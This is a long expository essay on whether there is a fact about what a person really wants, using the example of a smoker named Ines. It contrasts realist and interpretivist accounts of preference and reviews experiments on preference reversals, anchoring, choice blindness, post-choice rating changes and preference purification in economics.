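# Is There a Fact About What a Person Really Wants? Interpretivism and Realism About Preferences

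## What is in dispute when we ask what someone really wants?

Realism and interpretivism are rival accounts of what makes it true that a person wants something, or prefers one thing to another. Realists about preferences hold that what a person prefers is a fact about that person, which an observer can get right or wrong and which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Interpretivists (some authors write "interpretationists") hold that a person believes and wants whatever the best interpretation of that person includes, and many add that two interpretations can tie for best. Philosophers of mind have argued about this mostly in connection with belief, but the same question arises about wants when economists infer preferences from purchases and when relatives decide for an unconscious patient.

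Take Ines, who tells her friends that she wants to stop smoking but buys a packet of cigarettes most mornings. Someone who knows both facts could describe her in at least four ways. She might want to smoke and be insincere about stopping, perhaps to keep the peace at home. She might want to stop but be weak-willed. She might want both. Or perhaps nothing about her settles the matter, and none of the first three descriptions is uniquely correct.

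Most desires cause no such trouble, because their usual signs occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea would be a good idea. In Ines's case, these signs conflict. Her purchases are evidence that she wants to smoke, but her judgement about what would be good is evidence that she wants to stop. Her feelings may not help settle the question if she enjoys the first cigarette of the day and loathes the tenth.

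### The basic terms

A desire, or want, is an attitude towards a state of affairs that, together with a person's beliefs, explains what the person does. Ines's desire for a cigarette explains her walk to the shop only if she believes the shop sells cigarettes. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares one item with another. Part of the dispute is whether the ranking is a mental state, a disposition or a pattern in behaviour.

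The difference between the two matters if Ines wants both. Desires can conflict without contradiction, but logicians usually treat strict preference as asymmetric. With A ≻ B for "she prefers A to B", the rule is

A ≻ B → ¬(B ≻ A)

so if Ines ranks smoking above stopping, she does not also rank stopping above smoking. A report that she has both desires leaves the ranking open, and the ranking is usually what people are after when they ask what she *really* wants. She may have none. Some people cannot say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. In some cases of this sort reflection would uncover a ranking that was there already. In others the person could complete the ranking in several ways, or could not complete it at all.

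A disposition is what a person would do in given circumstances, whether or not the circumstances arise. Alex Byrne's *Interpretivism* (1998) gives an example that shows why actual behaviour is not enough evidence of what someone believes. You are walking alone, glimpse a rabbit in the grass, give no sign of having seen it, and soon forget it. You believed there was a rabbit ahead, since you would have said so if you had met a hunter a moment later. An observer who knew only what you did would miss the belief. Similarly, whether Ines would take a pill that ended her craving with no drawbacks bears on what she wants, even though nobody will ever offer her one.

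An interpretation is a complete assignment of beliefs and desires to a person. "She wants to smoke and talks insincerely" is only part of an interpretation, because if Ines is insincere, she must also want her friends to think of her in a certain way and believe that talk of stopping will bring this about. The base facts are what an interpretation must fit, such as behaviour, dispositions, sensory evidence or states of the brain. The standard of interpretation is the rule that ranks interpretations given the base facts.

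Robert Williams's theory, which builds on David Lewis's work, combines these parts. According to Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, the theory holds that the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is, to a first approximation, the one that makes best rational sense of the person given her perceptual evidence and her dispositions to act. Evidence and dispositions are the base facts, and rationality is the standard. A different standard may lead to a different interpretation of Ines. An interpreter who tries to make her rational has some reason not to call her weak-willed, but one who tries only to predict her successfully has no such reason if a weak-willed Ines is just as predictable.

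### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Ines's friends may be unable to tell what she wants for either of two reasons, and much of the dispute is about which reason is the right one.

Suppose someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You can work out that she did not buy six oranges, but not whether she bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives this textbook example of underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits several answers, though one of them may still be correct. A receipt would show how many of each she bought. If the receipt has burned and everyone has forgotten, the evidence may never improve, but she still bought a definite number of oranges.

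Suppose someone cuts one head off a two-headed man. Has he decapitated him? The riddle comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. Knowing every physical detail wouldn't help an observer answer, because the way people use the word "decapitate" doesn't cover the case. We could stipulate that the word means "remove a head", but that would change the question. This is a case of indeterminacy, in which all the facts together fit several answers and none is uniquely correct.

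If nothing settles what Ines wants, her preference is indeterminate. This is a much stronger claim than that her friends cannot tell what she wants. It also differs from the claim that she has no ranking. A realist can accept, as a fact about Ines, that she has never ranked smoking against stopping. If her preference is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether she ranks one above the other.

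People sometimes mistake underdetermination, where the available evidence doesn't settle a question, for indeterminacy, where the question has no answer. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Detectives once couldn't tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder, until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Realists about preferences suspect interpretivists of making this mistake and giving up an inquiry that might have succeeded.

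The philosopher W. V. O. Quine insisted on the distinction in an exchange with the linguist Noam Chomsky, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts. Quine had argued that no fact makes one translation of a foreign language the correct one. Chomsky objected that evidence always fits several theories, in physics as much as in linguistics, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem. Even if two translators accepted the same total theory of nature, which fixed every physical fact, they could attribute different theories of the world to a foreign speaker, and both attributions would fit everything the speaker is disposed to say. Quine held that if the physical facts don't determine the correct translation, there is no fact about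 which translation is correct, and he concluded that there is none.

Quine's argument depends heavily on his treating only the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour as relevant to meaning. Someone who thinks that brain states also bear on meaning can accept the rest of the argument and reject its conclusion. Similarly, whoever argues that Ines's wants are indeterminate has to name the base facts that the rival interpretations all fit, and a realist will look for a fact missing from the list. Other critics of Quine, including Simon Blackburn and John Searle, object that the indeterminacy would extend to the speaker's own words and thoughts, although speakers know what they mean. This objection has less force for wants, since people misjudge their own wants often enough that Ines's word alone does not settle what she wants.

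### The range of positions

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett contrasted two pictures of belief that also apply to desire. On the realist picture, whether someone has a particular belief is like whether she has a particular virus: it is a fact about her insides that an observer can often guess reliably. On the other picture, it is more like whether she has style or talent. At least six accounts of what a want or a preference is fall between these two pictures or outside them.

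The most straightforwardly realist account treats a desire as an inner state of the mind or brain that exists whether or not it ever shows. Functionalists also treat a desire as an inner state, but they identify it by its causal role. On their view, Ines's desire to stop smoking is whatever inner state leads her to take steps towards stopping, feel pleased at the prospect, notice reasons for it, and so on.

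Others hold that a desire is only a disposition. On the usual version, Ines wants to stop if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will probably make her stop. The reference to belief excludes mere tics, so a tendency to stutter does not count as a desire to stutter. But the account still includes some dispositions that are not desires. Dennis Stampe's counterexample, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault and becomes disposed to serve that way out of nerves, even though he does not want to double fault.

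A fourth group takes preferences to be real patterns in what people do that an observer can find or miss. Dennett's "mild realism" belongs here, though critics have disagreed about how real such patterns are. Dennett reports in *Real Patterns* that when he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, some philosophers objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions and others that they are obviously real.

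Interpretivists hold that a desire is a state of the whole person, not of some part inside. Ines has a desire because her conduct as a whole makes it right to interpret her as having it. Fictionalists deny that talk of wants aims to represent facts about the mind. As Mölder explains in *Belief*, they accept that such talk is true or false but think people use it for some other purpose.

Inner states, causal roles and dispositions all suit a realist, because Ines could have any of them even if no one interpreted her. Patterns are harder to classify. Byrne counts Dennett as an interpretivist because Dennett remarks that to believe something is to have that belief under one's best, most predictive interpretation.

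### Dependence on a standard and dependence on an interpreter

Interpretivists claim that what Ines wants depends on a standard of interpretation. It does not follow that what she wants is up to whoever happens to be looking at her, although interpretivism can sound like that view and some philosophers may hold it.

Byrne rejects interpretivism but defends it against this charge. In his formulation, a person believes something if and only if an Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to them. The Ideal Interpreter is an idealised human being who knows the relevant facts and makes no mistakes. Byrne compares this with a theory on which an act is good if and only if an Impartial Observer would judge it good. On that theory, a visitor from another society who disagreed with the Impartial Observer would be mistaken. Likewise, if Ines's mother thinks that Ines wants to stop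 and Ines's tobacconist thinks that she does not, the interpretivist can say that one of them is wrong. Two people who were physical duplicates in duplicate surroundings would also receive the same interpretation, and if it was indeterminate what one of them wanted, it would be indeterminate for the other.

Not all interpretivists need an ideal judge. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, describes interpretivism as the view that to believe is to be aptly interpretable as believing, whether or not anyone could find out what the person believes. Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis asked how the base facts determine a person's attitudes, not how anyone could discover them. Many philosophers use the word more broadly and include him.

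Mölder, who defends interpretivism, holds that attributing a belief to someone is never enough to give them that belief, since people can attribute beliefs on a whim. The attribution has to fit the person's behaviour, surroundings, background and other attitudes. Mölder also answers the objection that every category depends on some standard. Geologists defined a boulder by convention as a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across, but anyone with a tape measure can apply that definition. He argues that mental terms have no comparable test. Each time someone applies one, they have to fit varied information into a coherent whole, using a skill that nobody can write down as a set of rules.

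If what Ines wants depends on a standard of interpretation, it can still depend on who is interpreting her when there is more than one standard. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) draws on work in philosophy and psychology to argue that people attribute beliefs under many different norms. If the same is true of desires, a doctor planning treatment and a friend deciding whether to trust Ines's promises might each correctly apply a proper standard and reach different answers. To avoid that result, an interpretivist must show either that one standard is privileged or that the acceptable ones agree about Ines.

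### Why revealed preference does not answer the question

Economics seems to offer a way to avoid this dispute. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" by defining preferences in terms of choice, with no mention of mental states. On this approach, called revealed preference theory, Ines counts as preferring smoking because she buys cigarettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson in this. But Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks the theory still has considerable influence among them and notes that several philosophers have recently defended it.

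This definition of "prefers" may serve well enough in economics. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe the behaviourist outlook behind it as the view that preferences merely re-describe what people do. They defend the opposing view that preferences are real phenomena on a par with electrons. But if "prefers" only re-describes Ines's purchases, we cannot use it to determine whether those purchases express what she wants or frustrate it.

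An observer has to know what Ines believed even to infer a preference from her purchase. Suppose she would have bought nicotine gum but wrongly thought the shop had none. The observer then can't tell from her purchase how she ranks gum and cigarettes. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that the theory must give mental states a limited role by including beliefs in the description of the options, but argues that it survives. Guala concludes instead that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different underlying causes.

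The observer must also decide what Ines was choosing. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she plans to light a fire, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Ines might be choosing nicotine, ten minutes away from her desk, or the company of the colleagues who smoke by the back door. People also have preferences about outcomes they can't choose, such as whether their lottery ticket wins.

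Ines's choices may also conflict with one another. She might buy a packet of cigarettes at eight in the morning and at noon pay for a course that helps people stop smoking. An economist could interpret the same two purchases as a change of preference, a mistake on one of the two occasions, or a pair of consistent preferences, one about that morning and one about the rest of her life.

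## Do people have preferences before they choose, or make them in choosing?

An economist can call one of Ines's two purchases a mistake only if she had a preference that the purchase went against. Since around 1970, psychologists have tested whether people bring such preferences to a choice or form them while choosing. They usually ask about the same preference in two ways, or change a detail irrelevant to the options, and check whether the answer changes.

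### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose you can choose between two bets. The safe bet gives you a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives you a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. If you would rather play the safe bet, you should want at least as much money for giving it up as you would for the long shot. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted that many people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

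The two psychologists asked 173 male undergraduates to choose from pairs of bets like these and then, about an hour later, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safe bet from a pair, 127 of the students later priced the long shot higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference does not explain the result, because the students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

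These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested 14 students one at a time, with a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, and heard his earlier answers before giving the third. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes.

Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of their interview with one student who reversed his preferences. Three times he chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, which was the most it could pay, but he priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. Someone could exploit him by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safe bet he liked better, and buying the safe bet back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the same trades could then be repeated.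 Economists call this a money pump. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

Perhaps each student had one true preference and sometimes slipped when reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this idea against the proportions of each pair of answers, which in the first experiment were:

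| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | a = 0.085 | b = 0.425 |
| Chose the long shot | c = 0.031 | d = 0.459 |

Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that students slip at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

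The right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. Random errors around a single preference therefore can't fully explain the results, although the test doesn't rule out errors that push prices in one direction.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people use different information when choosing between bets than when pricing them. They tested this with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets. When the long shot had the bigger possible loss, students chose the safe bet 73% of the time, but when the safe bet had the bigger possible loss, they chose it only 34% of the time. The size of the loss didn't affect their prices. The size of the prize affected prices but not choices. Apparently, people naming a price start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible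 loss, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

A reversal could also mean that people's preferences are circular. To distinguish this from mispricing, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Someone who prices the long shot at $6 but takes $5 in cash over it has priced it too high by the standard of her own choices. If she prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, her preferences are circular. Overpricing of long shots was the main cause of reversals. They concluded that people violate procedure invariance, the principle that two ways of asking for the same preference should produce the same ranking. When people have to answer in dollars, they give more weight to information stated in dollars.

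Economists were sceptical at first. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described experiments they had designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals still occurred. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also reported reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

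Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which says that people have stable preferences but answer impulsively when a task is unfamiliar and little is at stake. With practice, feedback and real incentives, they find out what they prefer, and their choices become consistent. An experiment by Grether and James Cox supports this. When people priced bets in repeated auctions, the usual pattern of reversals faded after several rounds. But becoming consistent does not show that people discovered preferences they already had. Someone who has just lost points to a money pump has good reason to bring his choices and prices into line, whichever bet he preferred at first, and even if he had no preference between them.

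### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MIT business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Some students would actually have to buy a product on the terms they had given. For the keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, while those with numbers in the bottom fifth offered $16.

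Anyone who would pay at most $40 for a keyboard ranks it above $39 and below $41, so the price they would pay implies a preference. The students' rankings of products against money seem to have depended heavily on an irrelevant number, or anchor, but their rankings of similar products against each other did not. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

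They suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact price. Suppose a student would certainly buy the ordinary wine for less than $5 and certainly not for more than $30. If her number ends in 25, her existing preferences don't settle whether she would buy the wine at that price, but she has to answer. If she says yes, she will then value the better wine at more than $25, because she remembers her first answer and wants the later ones to agree with it. An economist who saw only her later answers would find them orderly and might conclude that she had known all along what wine was worth to her.

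The students might have been guessing at shop prices, so the next experiments used something shops don't sell, an unpleasant noise. After hearing 30 seconds of it, 132 people named the least money they would accept to hear it again for various lengths of time. People first asked about hearing it for 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, and nine rounds of practice did not narrow the gap between the groups.

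Markets did not narrow the gap between high and low anchors either. Ariely and colleagues had 53 people bid against one another in small groups for the chance to be paid for listening to noises. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from an anchor of $1 received an average of 59 cents a noise, compared with 8 cents for groups that had started from 10 cents. This is awkward for the discovered preference hypothesis, because the bidders had the practice, incentives and market that Plott recommends, yet the price each group converged on still depended on the anchor the experimenters had given it.

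In another experiment, 90 people also ranked five minutes of the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds. The anchor changed their prices but not their rankings. However, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) point out in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* that Ariely and colleagues also found an anchoring effect when people traded one experience directly for another, so the arbitrariness may not be limited to comparisons with money.

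Maniadis and colleagues repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The higher anchor raised the average price by 29%, about half the original effect, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they did not cap answers above a dollar, the difference vanished. They warned that a single small experiment was not conclusive. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, went further and argued that the study wasn't a failed replication. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, where rounding can hide even a large proportional effect, and the results were compatible with anything from no effect to a big one. Nobody can compare the two experiments in detail, because the original data no longer exist.

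*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reported three new experiments with ordinary products and combined the results with those of earlier experiments. On average, raising the anchor by a dollar raised the price people would pay by 23 cents. The effect was smaller than in the original study but still substantial, and asking people to recall what they had paid for similar things did not weaken it. *Anchoring in economics* (Maniadis), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, also found a moderate effect, smaller than early reports had suggested.

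The effect may depend on whether people think the anchor is informative. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds, reports a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives to answer well. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* reports that an obviously uninformative anchor had no effect, even in a large sample. But Yoon and colleagues found clear effects when people had drawn the number from a deck of cards. Outside the laboratory, *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (Li, Weigel and colleagues, 2025) repeated *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, which had measured residents' willingness to buy equipment for managing water runoff. The repeat study estimated an effect of 3.4%, with a margin of error that included zero.

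Arbitrary numbers often change what people will pay, though usually by much less than the keyboard figures suggest. If people take the anchor as a hint about what a keyboard is worth, it changes their beliefs, and they may have had a settled preference for not overpaying all along. The effect is evidence for construction only when people know the number means nothing, and the studies disagree most about those cases.

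### Defending a choice you did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed at once on only 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even counting everything they said afterwards. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made with as much confidence and detail as they explained their real choices. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face in their hand, such as her dark hair when they had picked a blonde. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

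The effect seemed to extend to more serious matters. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Johansson and others secretly altered voters' answers to a survey to favour the opposing coalition. The voters detected at most 22% of the changes, and as many as 48% of the voters were then willing to consider switching between the left and right coalitions. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) used the same method in three studies to manipulate religious attitudes.

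But people may notice a switch without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers tried a computer version on 41 people, showing each of them eight switched photographs. Participants objected on 56% of the switched trials. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. Between their objections and these later answers, participants identified 92% of the switches, with fewer than one false alarm each on average. Their pupils had also widened at the wrong photographs, even when they said nothing. Ten people never objected, but they remembered the switches as well as everyone else did. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the switches were part of the experiment.

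This experiment differs from the original in important ways. Participants had five seconds to look at the photograph before explaining their choice, and no conjuror was there to make a switch seem impossible. They were also guessing which photograph had scored higher in a competition rather than saying which they liked. But when 23 people chose faces by their own taste, the researchers again found that people noticed switches without reporting them, so the original figure of 13% probably understates how often people notice.

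The social setting seems to affect whether people report a switch. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Remington, White and colleagues doubt that politeness is the explanation, because 16 autistic adults showed choice blindness as often as 21 non-autistic adults did. But a difference could easily go undetected in groups that small.

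Even if every participant had missed the switch, they could still have had a preference when they chose, since a person can like one face better and forget a few seconds later which it was. But the experiments do show that fluent reasons are poor evidence that a preference came first. In the computer version, eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing a photograph they knew was the wrong one. Davidson's theory addresses how far people are nonetheless authorities on their own wants.

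### Ratings that change after a choice

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, choose between two of them, and then rate all of them again. The chosen product's rating rose and the rejected one's fell. Psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, meaning that people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something good and so come to think less of it.

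Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose you like a toaster at 6 and a radio at 5 on a ten-point scale, but your ratings vary a little from day to day, and on Monday you rate both 5.5. You then choose the toaster because you like it more. On Tuesday your ratings are as likely to be too high as too low, so on average you will give the toaster 6 and the radio 5. The gap has grown from zero to one though you like each product as much as before, and your choice revealed a preference that Monday's ratings didn't show.

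One answer to this objection is to add a group of people who rate everything twice and choose only afterwards. If the gap between the options they choose and those they reject grows from the first rating to the second, choosing can't be the cause, and experimenters can subtract this growth from the growth in the group that chose between ratings. Another answer is to have people choose between options they cannot see, so that the choice reveals nothing about what they already liked. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of studies that avoid the problem in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, and concluded that the change is real.

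The effect is not universal, though. In *Does choice change preferences*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic used lotteries with real payouts, effectively randomised people's initial choices, and found no effect on later preferences. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* also calls into question a related line of evidence for the broader theory of dissonance, in which people write an essay against their own view and then move towards the position they argued for.

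People may also come to prefer something because they wrongly believe that they chose it. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement, and their later preferences changed as a result. But a preference that changes after a choice may have existed before it. Brehm's participants could have preferred the toaster slightly on Monday and more strongly on Tuesday. Of the experiments so far, these least support the idea that people start with no preferences.

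### Slovic's construction and Chater's flat mind

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the possible views with three baseball umpires. The first says he calls balls and strikes as they are, the second says he calls them as he sees them, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the evidence about preferences mostly favoured the third umpire's view.

On Slovic's account, people have several methods for reaching an answer. They might start from a prominent number and adjust it, compare the options on whatever feature seems most important, or look for a reason that would justify one of them. The wording of the question and the form the answer must take influence which method they use, and that method produces the preference. Construction is supposed to happen mainly when a choice is unfamiliar or complicated, or when it sets one value against another. Psychologists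 who describe preferences as constructed generally accept that people already have preferences when a choice is simple and familiar, such as Nora's choice of tea every morning.

The psychologist Nick Chater makes a much stronger claim in *The Mind Is Flat*. He argues that we have no stored beliefs, motives or preferences for our answers to express. His first example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. Because she is a fictional character, it makes no sense to ask what she really wanted when she threw herself under the train, beyond what the novel tells us. Chater thinks much the same would be true of a real Anna who had survived. She could have explained what she wanted, but she would have been making up the explanation as she went along. On his view, the brain improvises one thought at a time, drawing on memories of earlier thoughts, and people seem consistent because they follow their own precedents.

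The precedents are plausible, and Ariely and colleagues give a similar explanation of how a first price shapes later ones. But improvising an answer doesn't show that there was nothing to report. Most people who are asked how many windows their home has don't have a number ready and have to imagine walking through the rooms. They produce the answer on the spot, but the number of windows was the same before anyone asked. Choice blindness is also weaker evidence for Chater than it once seemed, if many people notice the switch and remember what they chose.

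Chater's claim also depends on what a preference is. Suppose thousands of past cups have left traces in Nora's brain that will lead her to take tea over coffee tomorrow, however she is asked. Chater can deny that her brain stores a ranking, but someone who thinks preferences are dispositions will reply that she still has a preference. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson has similarly objected that research on construction neglects the tastes people have before they encounter a product. For example, you may already be disposed to love a fruit you have never heard of.

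### Three readings of the evidence

These experiments allow at least three interpretations. People may have had no relevant preference until someone asked. They may have had a stable preference all along and reported it badly. Or they may have many preferences, each tied to a particular context, and all of them real.

The idea that people have stable preferences but report them badly is most plausible for familiar comparisons, such as the better wine against the ordinary one. The test that ruled out random slips does not refute it, because errors may be systematic. A defender can say that the student with the roulette wheel preferred the safe bet all along and that naming prices distorted his answers. But his choices may be distorted too. In the experiment with 49 pairs, students neglected the size of the prize when choosing and the size of the loss when pricing, so someone who cares about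 both would have reason to distrust both answers.

If people who start from different anchors settle on the same valuation, that would be good evidence that they had a preference to discover. In the noise markets they didn't, at least over nine rounds. Plott could reply that they might have converged with more experience, and that hardly anyone needs a settled price for high-pitched noise. Both replies are reasonable, but the second implies that some preferences may not exist until people have a use for them.

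On the opposite view, people who are asked for a price may have no preference to report. This explains why an arbitrary first number could have a lasting influence on how much bidders asked to be paid to hear the noise. But the view doesn't hold for all preferences. The student with the $5 to $30 range prefers the wine to $3 and $50 to the wine, and she would have these preferences even if nobody had asked. She just has no ranking of the wine against $25. Ariely and colleagues also acknowledge that their students may have had values for the products that they couldn't retrieve. Their results alone can't show whether the students had no preference or had one they couldn't find.

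Some people in the experiments said they had different preferences in different contexts. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that he valued the long shot differently when he no longer had another bet to compare it with. Another admitted that he was using two inconsistent models and said he wouldn't change them. If they were right, asking which bet they *really* preferred leaves out the context, like asking whether someone really prefers soup or ice cream without mentioning the weather.

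Most of the students didn't take this way out. Nine of the 11 whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed at least one answer, which suggests that they saw a conflict between their choices and their prices, though the evidence is weakened by the interviewer's increasing pressure to change. A bigger problem for this way out is that if every new wording or anchor creates its own preference, attributing a preference to someone only re-describes what she did on that occasion, which was also the problem with revealed preference. To explain anything, a preference has to last from one occasion to another, as a taste for soup in winter does. A willingness to pay more after writing down a high social security number may last too, but few people would defend it once they knew where it came from. Whether economists should discount such preferences when they judge what makes people better off is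 a separate question.

None of the three readings fits all the evidence. It makes more sense to ask of each ranking whether people had it before they chose. People probably have stable rankings of familiar wines, and many probably had no price for a minute of noise. The bets are an intermediate case, because people may really prefer winning often to winning rarely, and winning a lot to winning a little, without having a ranking of the two bets.

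### Why construction does not establish interpretivism

It is tempting to conclude that if people make up their preferences as they go, what someone wants must be a matter of interpretation. This does not follow. Suppose Ines has never compared nicotine gum with nicotine patches. A pharmacist asks which she would like, and after a moment's thought she prefers the gum. She may now be in a definite state of mind that makes her reach for the gum, feel disappointed if the shop has run out, and choose gum again next week. A realist can hold that she prefers gum, that anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken, and that a minute ago she had no preference. Decisions and bruises also come into existence at particular moments, and nobody thinks that this makes them depend on interpretation. (The pharmacist's question helped to bring the preference about, which matters to anyone who wants to help people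 without steering them.)

Interpretivism allows for long-standing preferences. On an interpretivist view, someone who has chosen tea over coffee every day for 30 years has preferred tea all that time, because the best interpretation of those years includes that preference. When a preference began is a separate question from what makes it true that someone has it.

Research on self-knowledge can make the two harder to distinguish. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) argues that people understand themselves with the same interpretive mechanisms they use to understand others. If so, Ines may have to interpret her own behaviour to find out what she wants. Her preference could still exist independently of her interpretation, just as a broken bone is broken however a doctor reads the X-ray. An interpretivist must also claim that nothing makes Ines's interpretation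 right or wrong except how well it meets the standard.

Preference construction gives interpretivists some of their best examples. An interpreter could say that the student with the roulette wheel prefers the safe bet but lets large prizes distort his prices, that he prefers the long shot but becomes timid when he has to choose, or that he has no overall ranking of the two. Each description fits what he did. The cash choices that Tversky and colleagues used could favour the first description, but only if choices count for more than prices. A realist will expect some further fact about the student, perhaps in his brain, to show which description is correct. An interpretivist will ask which description makes the best sense of him, and may find that two do so equally well.

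## Is there a true preference beneath people's mistakes?

When a person's choices conflict, as Ines's two purchases do, many behavioural economists treat a choice as the product of a true preference and an error, and they try to recover the preference by removing the error. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, calls this preference purification. Economists want such a method because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, and they can't infer people's preferences directly from conflicting choices.

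### How to remove an error from a choice

In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food stands out most on the counter. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, add a customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is at the front. The director would like to put at the front whichever food Joe really prefers.

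She first records what Joe takes under each arrangement, then asks whether the food's position gives him any reason to choose differently. If it doesn't, cake at the front and cake at the back are the same option, and Joe has ranked cake above fruit on one day and below it on another. If he has a single consistent ranking, at least one of these choices must be a mistake. To find out which, she works out what he would take with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, the conditions Thaler and Sunstein list. She treats that imagined choice as his true preference, which economists also call his latent preference, and arranges the counter to match.

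Some economists do the same thing with a formula. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about gambles with her health, but her answers conflict with expected utility theory, under which people should weight the value of each outcome by its probability. The economists fit her answers to a model with extra terms for biases, such as distorting probabilities and minding losses more than equal gains. They then set those terms to their unbiased values, and the doctor uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

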